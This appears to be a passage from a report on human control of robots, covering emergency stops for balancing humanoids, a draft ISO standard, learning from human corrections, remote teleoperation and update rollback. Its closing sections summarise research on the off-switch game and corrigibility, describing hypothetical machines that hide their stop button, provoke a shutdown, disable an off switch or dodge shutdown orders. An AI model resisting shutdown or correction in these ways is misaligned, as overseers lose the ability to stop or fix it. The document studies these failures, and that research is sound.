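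All these manoeuvres conflict with the common requirement that a stop must not create new hazards. A robot that swings an arm to keep its balance, or steps back to kneel, may hit someone who was safe before the stop began. Prather and Keller conclude that nobody can eliminate the hazards of instability in an actively balanced robot, so standards can only reduce the risk and set how much is acceptable.

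### A standard still in draft

Existing safety standards mostly assume a robot with a stable base. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This includes four-legged robots and wheeled ones that balance. In mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, still several stages from publication. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 said in February that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish it around May 2028,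 according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't set requirements for robots in homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. This second exclusion is odd in one respect, because a remotely driven humanoid that loses power falls just as hard as an autonomous one.

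Federico Vicentini, who heads product safety at Boston Dynamics, leads the ISO working group. He told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise only the goal and leave designers to decide how to reach it. A robot could then sit, kneel or crouch, whichever suits its body. But workers would have to learn what each model does when they press the button. Someone used to a robot that sits might stand too close to one that steps backwards first.

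Some manufacturers don't intend to wait for the standard. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working without barriers within 18 months of October 2026, just before the standard is due. Agility says its fifth-generation robot will work without barriers at a safe distance from people. China wants to be able to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 units, according to Xinhua, and in June it launched an initiative to bring them into regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026.

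*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, which lag behind the technology. Prather and Keller say that there is no agreed test for balance and that each manufacturer currently has to prove for itself that its robot is safe enough.

### Keeping the stop separate from the AI

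People most need a stop button when the robot's main software has made a mistake. If that software also has to process the stop order, the fault that makes the robot dangerous can also keep it from stopping, a problem that a separate circuit avoids.

It is also much easier to test. A safety relay has a few parts that can fail in a few ways, and an engineer can check each of them. Digit's safety computer meets "performance level d", according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. This standard grade allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about one in 114 years of continuous use. Nobody can make a comparable claim for a large neural network by inspecting its parts, and the network would need to be assessed again after each update.

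Spot's stop service is less independent than a factory circuit. Boston Dynamics describes it as implemented in software, although the robot's firmware checks the main connection. The service relies on regular check-in messages, and developers can allow up to 65,530 seconds (just over 18 hours) between them on that connection. At that setting, the battery would run out long before the robot detected the lost connection. Since software version 3.3, developers can also run the robot without the service.

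Complete separation is impossible on a robot that has to kneel, because kneeling needs the balance software. Prather and Keller therefore treat balancing as part of the safety system, and doubt that the usual grades are enough. Those grades measure failures per hour, but a robot can slip on a wet floor even when every component is working.

In a sensible compromise, a simple safety computer would receive the stop order, signal the balance software to make the robot kneel, and start a timer. If the robot wasn't down when the time ran out, the safety computer would cut the power. The AI that chooses tasks and processes speech would not be involved and could not block the stop. If the balance software had failed, the robot would fall, but it would probably have fallen without the order.

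The length of the timer is a problem because a robot that needs 3 seconds to kneel could go on crushing someone's hand for that long. Designers can add a second button that cuts power at once, but then a frightened person has to choose between the two. It may be better for the robot to release its grip before kneeling, although it could then drop a heavy box on the person.

AI is nevertheless becoming part of robots' safety systems. Agility is building its human-detection system on a computing platform from NVIDIA, which describes AI-driven safety as "the key". This doesn't have to compromise the stop button, because a detector that can only trigger additional stops can't block a person's stop command, though it may miss someone.

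Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that robots should assess the context and slow down, reroute or pause rather than default to a full emergency stop. That makes sense when the robot's own sensors detect a problem. It would be a bad rule for a human's order to stop, because the person may be trying to overrule the robot's assessment. Formal models address the separate problem of whether a machine has an incentive to accept shutdown.

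### What "suspend at any time" can mean

The Chinese code's right to suspend an AI system at any time could mean that a person may give the order at any moment, or that the robot must stop moving as soon as they give it. No heavy machine can meet the second requirement exactly. Factory arms come close enough that the difference between the two meanings doesn't matter much, but with a walking robot that difference can affect whether someone gets hurt.

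Aircraft are a more extreme case. An air traffic controller can order a plane to land, but the plane can't stop in mid-air, and if its engines are switched off, it keeps gliding. A car can stop within seconds, but robotaxis that halted in San Francisco's traffic blocked emergency crews. In each case, the order can take effect immediately, but the machine takes longer to reach a safe state.

It therefore seems more sensible to read the right as a right to order the robot to stop, which also fits the Chinese verb for breaking something off partway. A two-legged robot can comply if it starts its stopping sequence at once, cannot refuse, and finishes within a published time. Without a time limit, a manufacturer could describe almost any delay as part of the stop. Under this reading, the person decides at run time whether the robot stops, but the designers have already decided how it does so.

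The designers' choice is hardest when the robot is supporting someone. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to help elderly people out of bed, a task that today's standards for robots working alongside people don't cover. If a nurse orders a stop halfway through, cutting the power could drop the patient, and kneeling could pull the patient down. The robot would first have to lower the patient back onto the bed, so it would keep moving for several seconds after the order.

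## Robots that learn from human corrections

If a nurse stops a robot that is lifting a patient badly, a robot that doesn't learn from corrections will lift the next patient the same way unless someone changes its software. When a robot does learn from them, a person who takes over for a few seconds may also change how it moves next week. Its movements come from a policy, which is a learned rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does. People therefore also have to control what the policy learns from and when a new version replaces the old one.

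The table follows a simplified home robot that folds laundry.

| Stage | Who has the most control | What they can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers, who choose the body, the speed limits and the stop | How each owner will use the robot |
| Training | Operators, who demonstrate folding and correct mistakes | What else the policy picks up from their movements |
| Testing | Engineers, who choose the trials and the pass mark | Homes unlike the test rooms |
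| Release | The manager who approves one version | How later versions behave |
| Operation | The owner, who starts and stops the robot, or a remote operator the owner has let in | Each movement while the robot works alone |
| Updating | The company, which chooses the new training data | Old skills that the update alters by accident |
| Retirement | The owner, who switches the robot off | What the company's other robots learned from it |

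### Why small errors grow

Most such policies start with imitation learning. A person performs the task dozens or hundreds of times, usually by teleoperation, while a computer records what the robot senses and how the person moves it. Engineers then train the policy to produce similar movements in similar situations. People control the robot at this stage mainly through their choice of demonstrations, because nobody writes explicit rules for actions such as folding a sleeve.

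The policy copies people well only in situations like the recorded ones. If it grips a towel too far to the left, the towel hangs in a way that no demonstration contains, so the policy's next movement is likely to be worse. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that, in the worst case, a policy that makes a mistake with probability *ε* per step in the situations the demonstrator met can average as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes in a task of *T* steps. If *ε* is 0.1% and *T* is 100, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors never led to further errors.

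Errors add up even when they don't cause one another. If a robot has a 1% chance at each step of making an error that ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If a person catches nine errors in ten, the chance of an uncaught error falls to 0.1% per step, and the robot succeeds about 90% of the time. This takes roughly one intervention per task and someone to watch all 100 steps. To get the same result with nobody watching, training would have to cut the policy's error rate tenfold.

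### Turning corrections into training data

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples in the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to. Researchers first train a policy on an expert's demonstrations of the task. The robot then runs that policy while the expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches. The researchers add these corrections to the earlier data, retrain the policy and repeat the process. If the expert could recover from the robot's mistakes within a few steps, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of steps in the task, *T*, instead of *T*².

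In the simplest version, the expert's answers train the robot but don't affect the run in progress. This lack of control did no harm in a racing game and Super Mario Bros., two of the tests that Ross and colleagues used. A later version, HG-DAgger, suits real machines better because the person takes over when the policy performs poorly. This rescues the task, and the person's movements become the training data that improves the policy.

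Corrections can be hard to learn from. If a robot drops a cup, the correction shows it how to pick the cup up, but it would be more useful to learn how to carry the cup without dropping it. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the operator finish such a correction, put the objects back and demonstrate the whole task from the same starting point.

It may also be unclear why the person stepped in. Someone who makes the robot lift a cup higher might be avoiding a bowl, or might have noticed that the cup is full. *OopsieRecover* (2026) describes a method that pairs each correction with words, as SRT-H's developers did in surgery, and uses a model trained on pictures and text to propose an explanation that could apply in other situations. On real robots, the method reached 61.0% task progress, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

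People don't always correct robots well either. In a *Q-OIL* (2026) experiment, eight people familiar with teleoperation supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would give 50%. Humanoids are even harder to take over. *ROVE* (2026) treats human corrections of humanoids as mixed in quality and cites earlier work in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made the robot's pose jump.

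### Stepping in or waiting for a request

In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to intervene, so they have to watch the robot all the time. Participants in *Q-OIL* tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled. Waiting for a stall works when a robot is fumbling with a sleeve, but a robot that quickly swings a glass into a tap doesn't stall before it hits, so the person would step in too late.

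Alternatively, the robot can request help, for instance when its situation looks unfamiliar or it estimates a high risk of failure. One person can then help many robots. But like a Waymo car, the robot may not ask when its software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision. The 2026 study *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* combines the two approaches. People supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors, and when it sent an alert, they decided whether it needed their help.

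Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, propose a way to score how well a fleet uses its people, called return on human effort. For *M* people and *N* robots, it is the expected value of

(*M*/*N*) × total reward / (1 + total time people spend helping).

The reward measures how well the robots do their tasks, and the 1 prevents division by zero if nobody helps. *M* and *N* stay fixed within one fleet, so the score is essentially reward per minute of help.

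Reward per minute of human help is a sensible measure of efficiency but a poor measure of control. If each finished task earns a reward of 1, a fleet that finishes 2,000 tasks with 500 minutes of help scores about 4. If the robots ask for help less often and finish only 1,500 tasks with 100 minutes of help, they score about 15, nearly four times as much, even though they finish 500 fewer tasks. The measure also leaves out the time people spend watching or waiting without helping.

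With 100 simulated robots, Hoque and colleagues' method for assigning people to robots scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. They also ran a block-pushing experiment with four real robot arms and two remote operators. At the start of training, their method leaves stuck robots idle so that people can steer others, which produces more useful data. A robotaxi company can't leave a stuck car idle the way a laboratory can leave a robot, because the car might be blocking an ambulance.

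### How much corrections improve a robot

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines human corrections with reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries out actions and training favours those that lead to a reward. The system typically started from 20 to 30 demonstrations. A classifier detected success from camera images, and on most tasks a person with a 3D mouse could take over at any point.

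Training a robot with HIL-SERL took between 1 and 2.5 hours for most tasks, such as inserting a memory card, and 6 hours for fitting a timing belt. The robot then succeeded in all 100 test trials of nearly every task. Imitation learning, mostly HG-DAgger with a similar amount of human help, succeeded in 49.7% of trials on average. HIL-SERL took 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for imitation learning, because reinforcement learning can find quicker movements than the person demonstrated.

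Luo and colleagues then removed the corrections from three tasks and supplied about ten times as many demonstrations instead. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for a car dashboard. It stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan, a movement that people can't usefully correct midway.

Physical Intelligence, an American company, has applied a related method to a much larger model. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failures. For assembling cardboard boxes, each of two training rounds used 600 trials that the robot did alone and 360 with expert interventions. After the second round, the robot completed twice as many boxes per hour.

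Amin and colleagues mark every human correction as a good action during training, which they say is reasonable if experts always correct well. *Q-OIL*'s figures suggest that assuming good corrections is optimistic, at least for supervisors who aren't experts. Amin and colleagues also concede that interventions disrupt the robot, vary in quality and can't be used to teach subtle things such as overall speed.

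Human control increases the robot's capability in these experiments. A Mars rover covers less ground if it has to wait for approval, but a robot arm may later work faster because it learned from a person's interruptions. The arm can also do useful work before it is good enough to be left alone. Ankile and colleagues report that, with an operator stepping in, the robot completed 98% of the episodes collected for training.

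### Whether the gain lasts when people leave

A success rate recorded during training is a poor measure of what the robot can do alone, because the person's correction often finishes the task. *HiFun* (2026) therefore tracks how often people intervene. Its method for training robot hands brought the intervention rate close to zero within an hour on six tasks. HIL-SERL, with the same operator controls, still needed frequent help after an hour. So HIL-SERL's near-perfect results on its own tasks don't carry over to every kind of robot.

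Success rates also depend on where the objects start. In a simulation by Ankile and colleagues, HIL-SERL's success rate dropped from 94% to 2% when the objects could start in a wider range of positions. In another of their examples, a policy succeeded 86% of the time, but 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. If all positions are equally likely, it fails about half the time in that quarter and about 1% of the time elsewhere. A supervisor who mostly sees the easy positions could decide too early that the robot no longer needs watching.

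Ankile and colleagues send operators back to positions where the policy failed, and to ones it hasn't tried. Combined with software that chooses among the policy's proposed actions, this approach raised final success by 10 to 34 percentage points over HG-DAgger across three real tasks and 2,550 test episodes. The approach also gives the operator more to do. With ordinary sampling, the operator becomes more passive as the policy improves and needs fewer corrections, much as Bainbridge described.

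*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides the best evidence that robots can keep improving without corrections. In the experiment, up to 96 robots shared one policy. Experts first demonstrated the tasks and corrected the robots, then stopped. After each failure, the software took up to three seconds of data from shortly before the end of the failed run and searched the fleet's successful runs for similar moments. It then trained the policy more heavily on what the robots had done at those moments in the successful runs.

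Training on human corrections raised success on a phone-packaging task from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five tasks, with 120 trials each, the final policies succeeded 93.3% to 99.2% of the time on two robots that had supplied no training data. The phone-packaging policy failed twice in 120 trials, so a robot packing one phone a minute would fail about once an hour. A factory may be able to tolerate that, but a kitchen robot that dropped glasses that often would break a lot of them.

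People still reset the objects and marked each run as a success or a failure. They no longer steered the robots but still decided what counted as success, which is a coarser kind of control. If the people marking a laundry robot look only at the finished pile, the robot could learn to fold quickly by pulling hard on the clothes.

### A remote operator in the home

Homes vary more than factories, so the American-Norwegian company 1X plans to have people help its humanoid robot NEO with chores it hasn't learned. NEO is supposed to do simple chores alone, but the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. Each session also supplies training data.

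The operator sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head. The operator can also hear what happens there, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The owner must schedule each session and then admit the operator by voice or phone. Coloured rings on the robot's ears show that a person is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and let owners put rooms off limits.

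These protections have limits and drawbacks. Blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, as smartmania.cz points out, and a robot that isn't allowed in the bathroom can't clean it, even when no operator is involved. Owners can decline to share data, but if many do, 1X will have less data to train NEO to work without operators. BGR also reports worries about hackers, who could move the robot around the house as well as see through its camera.

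As described, the service is mainly for getting chores done and is a poor safeguard. An operator can't connect uninvited, so nobody at 1X is ready to step in while NEO works alone, and whoever is at home has to stop it if necessary. For 1X to control every robot at all times, an employee would have to watch every home continuously, which most owners would presumably find worse than occasional breakages. Owners can avoid this by controlling NEO themselves through a headset, but that is of little use if they bought it to save time.

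NEO is also slow under human control. In an early demonstration for journalists, with a person controlling it throughout, it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment. It also nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

1X began taking pre-orders for its home robot, NEO, in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July 2026 that deliveries to American homes were due at the end of the year, with operators handling work that NEO couldn't yet do. The same month, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, wrote that NEO's new hands were impressive but that it still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores. On 25 October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра (2026), in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры*, still described NEO as working under an operator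 in a headset. 1X's California factory is producing robots, but customers outside the United States will have to wait until at least 2027.

### When an update changes the robot

The tests a company runs before releasing a robot cover only one policy, and each round of learning produces a new one. The same network weights may affect many skills, so training the robot to fold towels better can change how it grips a wine glass. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) warns that ordinary fine-tuning, where engineers train an existing model further on new examples, can make the model lose earlier skills.

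An update can also improve one measure of performance while worsening another. After the first training round for box assembly, Amin and colleagues' robot succeeded more often but completed fewer boxes per hour, a slowdown that testing only the success rate would not have revealed.

Engineers disagree somewhat about where each update should start. Amin and colleagues go back to the original pre-trained model each time, which they found helps avoid gradual drift. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) points out that a policy retrained from the original may lose a skill that an earlier update added. Its system therefore tests each candidate policy on previously adopted skills as well as new ones, and returns to the old policy early if the candidate clearly fails. A language model checks whether the robot achieved each new skill, so human control of the update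 depends partly on trusting that model.

Retesting everything is slow. Showing that a skill fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours of robot time for one skill, and a company that updates its robots every week would have to repeat the tests every week. Fifty robots could finish in five hours, but people would still have to reset the objects and judge the results.

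Keeping the policy fixed while people test it helps, because all the results then apply to the same policy. Ankile and colleagues do this within each round of data collection. *Dream to Remember* (2026) goes further by leaving the original policy's weights unchanged and adding a small module that steers the policy towards new tasks. In two sets of simulated tasks and on a real arm, this worked as well as fine-tuning on the new task and preserved old skills substantially better. Removing the module should also restore the old behaviour exactly. The policy and module still need testing together, because steering can make a familiar policy move in new ways.

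*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends starting high-risk tasks in simulation or a restricted workspace, expanding the robots' use gradually, and keeping earlier versions available to reinstall. Companies can also send an update to a few robots first, but this catches common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose a company has 10,000 home robots, each doing ten tasks a day, and an update causes an average of one accident per 10,000 tasks. A three-day trial on 100 robots would cover 3,000 tasks and have only a 26% chance of producing an accident, but if all the robots had the update, there would be about ten accidents a day.

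Rollback then limits the damage if someone notices the pattern and the robots are online. It is one way to meet the European requirement that people can correct a self-changing machine at all times. It can't repair anything the robot has broken, and it may bring back the fault that the update was meant to fix. Other software may also have adapted to the new version. The system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* stores advice about which skills work, and changing the policy doesn't automatically change that advice. The developers mark affected advice for retesting after an update, and would presumably need to do the same after a rollback.

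Owners have little say in how updates change their robots unless the company lets them postpone the updates. Owners who postpone keep a robot whose behavior they know, along with any faults the company has since fixed. If thousands of owners postpone, the company has to support many versions at once, and its latest tests apply to only some of the robots in use.

### Retiring a robot that has taught others

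What a home robot has learned may remain in the policy it shares with other robots, even after its owner switches it off permanently. Deleting the recordings of someone's kitchen doesn't remove their influence from a network that has already trained on them. The surest way to remove it is to retrain the network without those recordings, which is expensive to do for one household.

The company also has to retire old policies, which conflicts with keeping them for rollback. If one version turns out to crush fingers, engineers should make it impossible to reinstall, even if that leaves no recent version to return to. If the company closes, an owner could still have a working robot and stop button, but the robot could no longer do any chore that needed one of the company's remote operators.

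## Formal models of an obedient robot

A robot that plans its way towards a goal could itself become an obstacle to human control, because switching it off would usually keep it from reaching the goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Even without a survival instinct, such a robot could end up guarding its off switch because it compares plans and finds that those in which someone switches it off rarely succeed.

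Researchers use small mathematical models to study what a robot that pursues its goal perfectly would do when a person tries to stop it. The models leave out motors and radio links.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot considering an action worth *U* to a person. The robot aims to do what is best for that person but doesn't know *U*, which may be negative. It can act at once, which yields *U*; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for the person, who knows *U*, to allow the action or switch the robot off.

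A perfectly rational person allows the action if *U* is positive and presses the switch if it is negative. Deferring therefore yields *U* or 0, whichever is larger, so its expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, its average can't be lower than the value of acting, E[*U*], or the value of switching off, 0. If the robot's beliefs allow *U* to be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than either alternative.

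The robot gains from waiting because the person's choice depends on *U*. If people pressed the switch at random, a press would give the robot no information about *U*, and waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

Suppose a home robot is about to throw out a stack of papers. Throwing them out is worth +10 if they are rubbish and −20 if the owner needs them, and the robot estimates a 70% chance that they are rubbish. The expected value of acting is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, while the expected value of deferring to an owner who stops it only when the papers are needed is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

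Real owners make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *ε*, deferring is worth 7(1 − *ε*) − 6*ε* = 7 − 13*ε*, which is still better than acting as long as *ε* is below 6/13, about 46%. The result is very different if the robot is 98% sure.

| | 70% sure | 98% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | 9.4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect person | 7 | 9.8 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability *ε* | 7 − 13*ε* | 9.8 − 10.2*ε* |
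| Deferring is best if *ε* is below | 46% | 4% |

The confident robot has much more to lose than to gain from asking. The owner could save it from an average loss of only 0.4, while a mistaken owner would usually block a useful action.

Waiting for an answer also reduces the value of deferring, by an amount *c*. With an owner who errs 10% of the time, the less confident robot should ask as long as *c* is below 4.7, while the confident robot shouldn't ask even if the answer is instant. With an owner who errs only 1% of the time, the confident robot should ask if *c* is below about 0.3. *c* is close to zero for papers on a table, but for a car approaching a hazard it can exceed any value the person's answer could add, which restates the timing condition.

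A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, while *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses a fixed probability that the person acts rationally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and error. It finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics and says that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assumptions about belief and error are typically unrealistic.

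The original paper gives an example of when a robot should not defer: a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, which corresponds to the right-hand column of the table with a large *ε*.

Designers can't make robots both obedient and useful simply by making them very unsure of themselves. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A laundry robot that asked its owner about every sock would never need to disable its off switch, but it wouldn't save the owner much time.

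### What a robot loses by always obeying

The person in the off-switch game can only allow or stop one action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who can order any action and a robot that can obey or do something else. The robot doesn't know what the person values and has to infer it from the orders.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" defines a robot's autonomy advantage as the extra value it achieves, on average, compared with following orders. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, because it carries out the person's mistakes as well as their good decisions. The Waymo car in Austin did no better than the person it had asked when it acted on that person's wrong answer about a school bus.

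Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that has a correct model of the person and updates its beliefs properly after each order never does worse on average than one that always obeys. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn from them because their orders are less reliable.

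Whether a robot does better by sometimes disobeying depends on how well it tells good orders from bad ones. Suppose a person gives the right order 90% of the time, so a robot that always obeys succeeds 90% of the time. If another robot corrects half of the bad orders and never overrules a good one, it succeeds 95% of the time. If it also overrules one good order in ten, its success rate falls to 86%. To do better than the robot that always obeys, it must overrule fewer than about one in 18 good orders.

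A robot is likely to overrule good orders if its model leaves out something that people care about. Suppose a hospital robot's model includes speed and breakages but not noise, and a nurse orders it to take a longer, carpeted corridor at night. No weighting of speed and breakages makes the longer route better, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes the shorter, noisier route past sleeping patients.

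In the simulations, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

They also suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether each one, taken alone, could fit its model. If orders often don't fit, the robot goes on obeying. In simulation, this worked better than letting the robot act independently from the start when features were missing, and equally well when none were. The test would detect the missing noise feature only if the nurse's first ten orders included one given at night.

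*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that even a person who always chooses the best action for their goal can leave the robot unsure what that goal is, because the same action may be best for two different goals. For example, a nurse might send the robot to the supply room to fetch bandages or to tidy the shelves. If going there is the only sensible first step for both, a robot that considered the two goals equally likely before it was sent should still consider them equally likely when it arrives.

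### The argument for obeying anyway

These results mostly assume that the robot's beliefs are sound. The best argument for unconditional obedience is that people press stop buttons when they suspect a fault, and the robot's confidence may be part of that fault.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes this argument with a game in which a programmer has made a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to serve goals that only the person knows. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1, while a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it scores the −50 outcome as +54.

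The person knows when the risky action is harmful and can order the robot to shut down, but the faulty robot carries on because it calculates that doing so is worth 54. This happens in 5% of games and lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5 per game. The other 95% of games can add at most 1.9 to that average, so the person loses overall whatever orders they give.

If engineers instead hard-code the robot to shut down when ordered, the person can gain an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the shutdown order is unavailable, it does so, and the person loses again. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, and should work even when they have made large errors elsewhere. The same reasoning supports keeping a stop circuit separate from a robot's main software. However, the module helps only if the robot has no incentive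 to remove or avoid it, and Carey does not construct such a robot.

The papers example gives a rough idea of when obedience is worthwhile. Suppose a fault makes the robot 98% sure that the papers are rubbish, when the true chance is 70%. If its owner errs 10% of the time, the robot calculates an expected value of 9.4 for acting and about 8.8 for asking, so it acts. At the true chance of 70%, the expected values are 1 for acting and 5.7 for asking.

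A rule that the robot must always ask therefore gains 4.7 if the robot's confidence is faulty and loses about 0.6 if it is sound. The rule is worth having if the chance of a fault is above roughly 12%. That is high for a tested product, so the rule looks too strict for papers. If the possible loss were 200 instead of 20, though, the robot would do better to ask even if its confidence were sound.

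The robot could in principle account for the chance that its own calculation is faulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that designers represent a robot's uncertainty accurately, which would include this chance. But the fault may be in the part that calculates the uncertainty.

A robot is also uncertain only about the questions its designers leave open. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical machine built to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it watches people closely to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, because its designers had not made it unsure about the goal itself.

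*The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the robot must also have no other source of the same information, a condition Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already conceded. If the robot could learn from the owner's emails whether the papers matter, it might disable the switch, read the emails and decide for itself.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues extended the off-switch game to players who know different things and found that private information can lead a robot to resist shutdown even when it has exactly the right goal. For example, a robot might detect a gas leak and start moving a patient, and a nurse who can't smell gas might order it to stop. The patient is better off if the robot continues. But a robot with a broken gas sensor would behave the same way, and the nurse can't tell the two apart.

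### Who decides when an exception applies

A natural compromise is to make the robot obey except in certain circumstances. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) includes this in its definition, which requires that a machine not try to prevent shutdown requests "in circumstances *C*". The desirable shutdown behaviour may depend on the circumstances, such as when a walking robot is holding a patient.

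The objection is that something has to determine whether the robot is in circumstances *C*. If the exception is "unless the order is clearly mistaken", the robot's own software applies it. A faulty robot will tend to classify orders to stop it as mistaken, so the exception fails in the cases the stop button is meant for.

This objection is much weaker against exceptions that a simple device can check. Milli and colleagues give the example of a car that shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. A key or a password can prevent that, so the car doesn't have to judge whether the child's order is wise. A weight sensor could detect that a robot is holding someone, so that the robot lowers them before it shuts down. Sensors fail too, but engineers can test them separately from the software that chooses the robot's goals.

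The objection also applies more to orders to stop than to orders in general. A robot can accept every stop order and still refuse an order to drive into a cyclist. Milli and colleagues' result counts against obeying every order, whereas Carey's argument is about shutdown, so the two conflict less than they seem to.

### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a machine corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. It must tolerate or help with attempts to change it or switch it off, and must not deceive or manipulate its makers. It should also repair a broken stop button, or at least report it, and preserve people's ability to correct it and any machines it builds.

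Formal models of an obedient robot focus on shutdown because it is the simplest kind of correction. The robot has a normal goal, such as finishing a building, and a second goal of shutting down, which replaces the first when someone presses a button. The difficulty is deciding how much reward to attach to shutting down.

Suppose the normal job is worth 10 to the machine, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The machine can hide the button to cut that chance to 10%, or misbehave to raise it to 90%. Doing either reduces the value of the normal job to 9. The table shows the machine's average score for each choice.

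| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward is too low, the machine scores best by hiding the button, and if it is too high, by behaving badly enough to make someone press it. In this example, leaving the button alone scores best only if the reward is between about 7.75 and 10.25. The fewer points the machine loses by hiding the button or provoking a press, the closer the reward has to be to the value of the normal job.

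The value of the normal job changes as the machine works, so the reward has to change with it. Soares and colleagues adapt a method called utility indifference, which continually adjusts the reward so that the machine's expected score is the same whether or not anyone presses the button. They prove that the machine shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any of its normal score just to change the chance of a press.

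The method has two serious flaws, which they also prove. First, the machine won't give up anything, however small, to keep its shutdown working properly. If it writes software for a building site's cranes, it won't spend an extra minute making them obey the stop button, however dangerous an unstoppable crane would be. Second, it behaves as if the button will never be pressed, which can lead to strange plans. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the machine if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The machine does best by building a small arm that presses its own button on tails, because the button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads.

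Soares and colleagues conclude that no proposal meets all their requirements. They add that it is hard to define what shutting down means for a machine in the middle of a job. If the machine is controlling heavy equipment, stopping at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling what it has built could take days. Designers of walking robots face the same question on a smaller scale.

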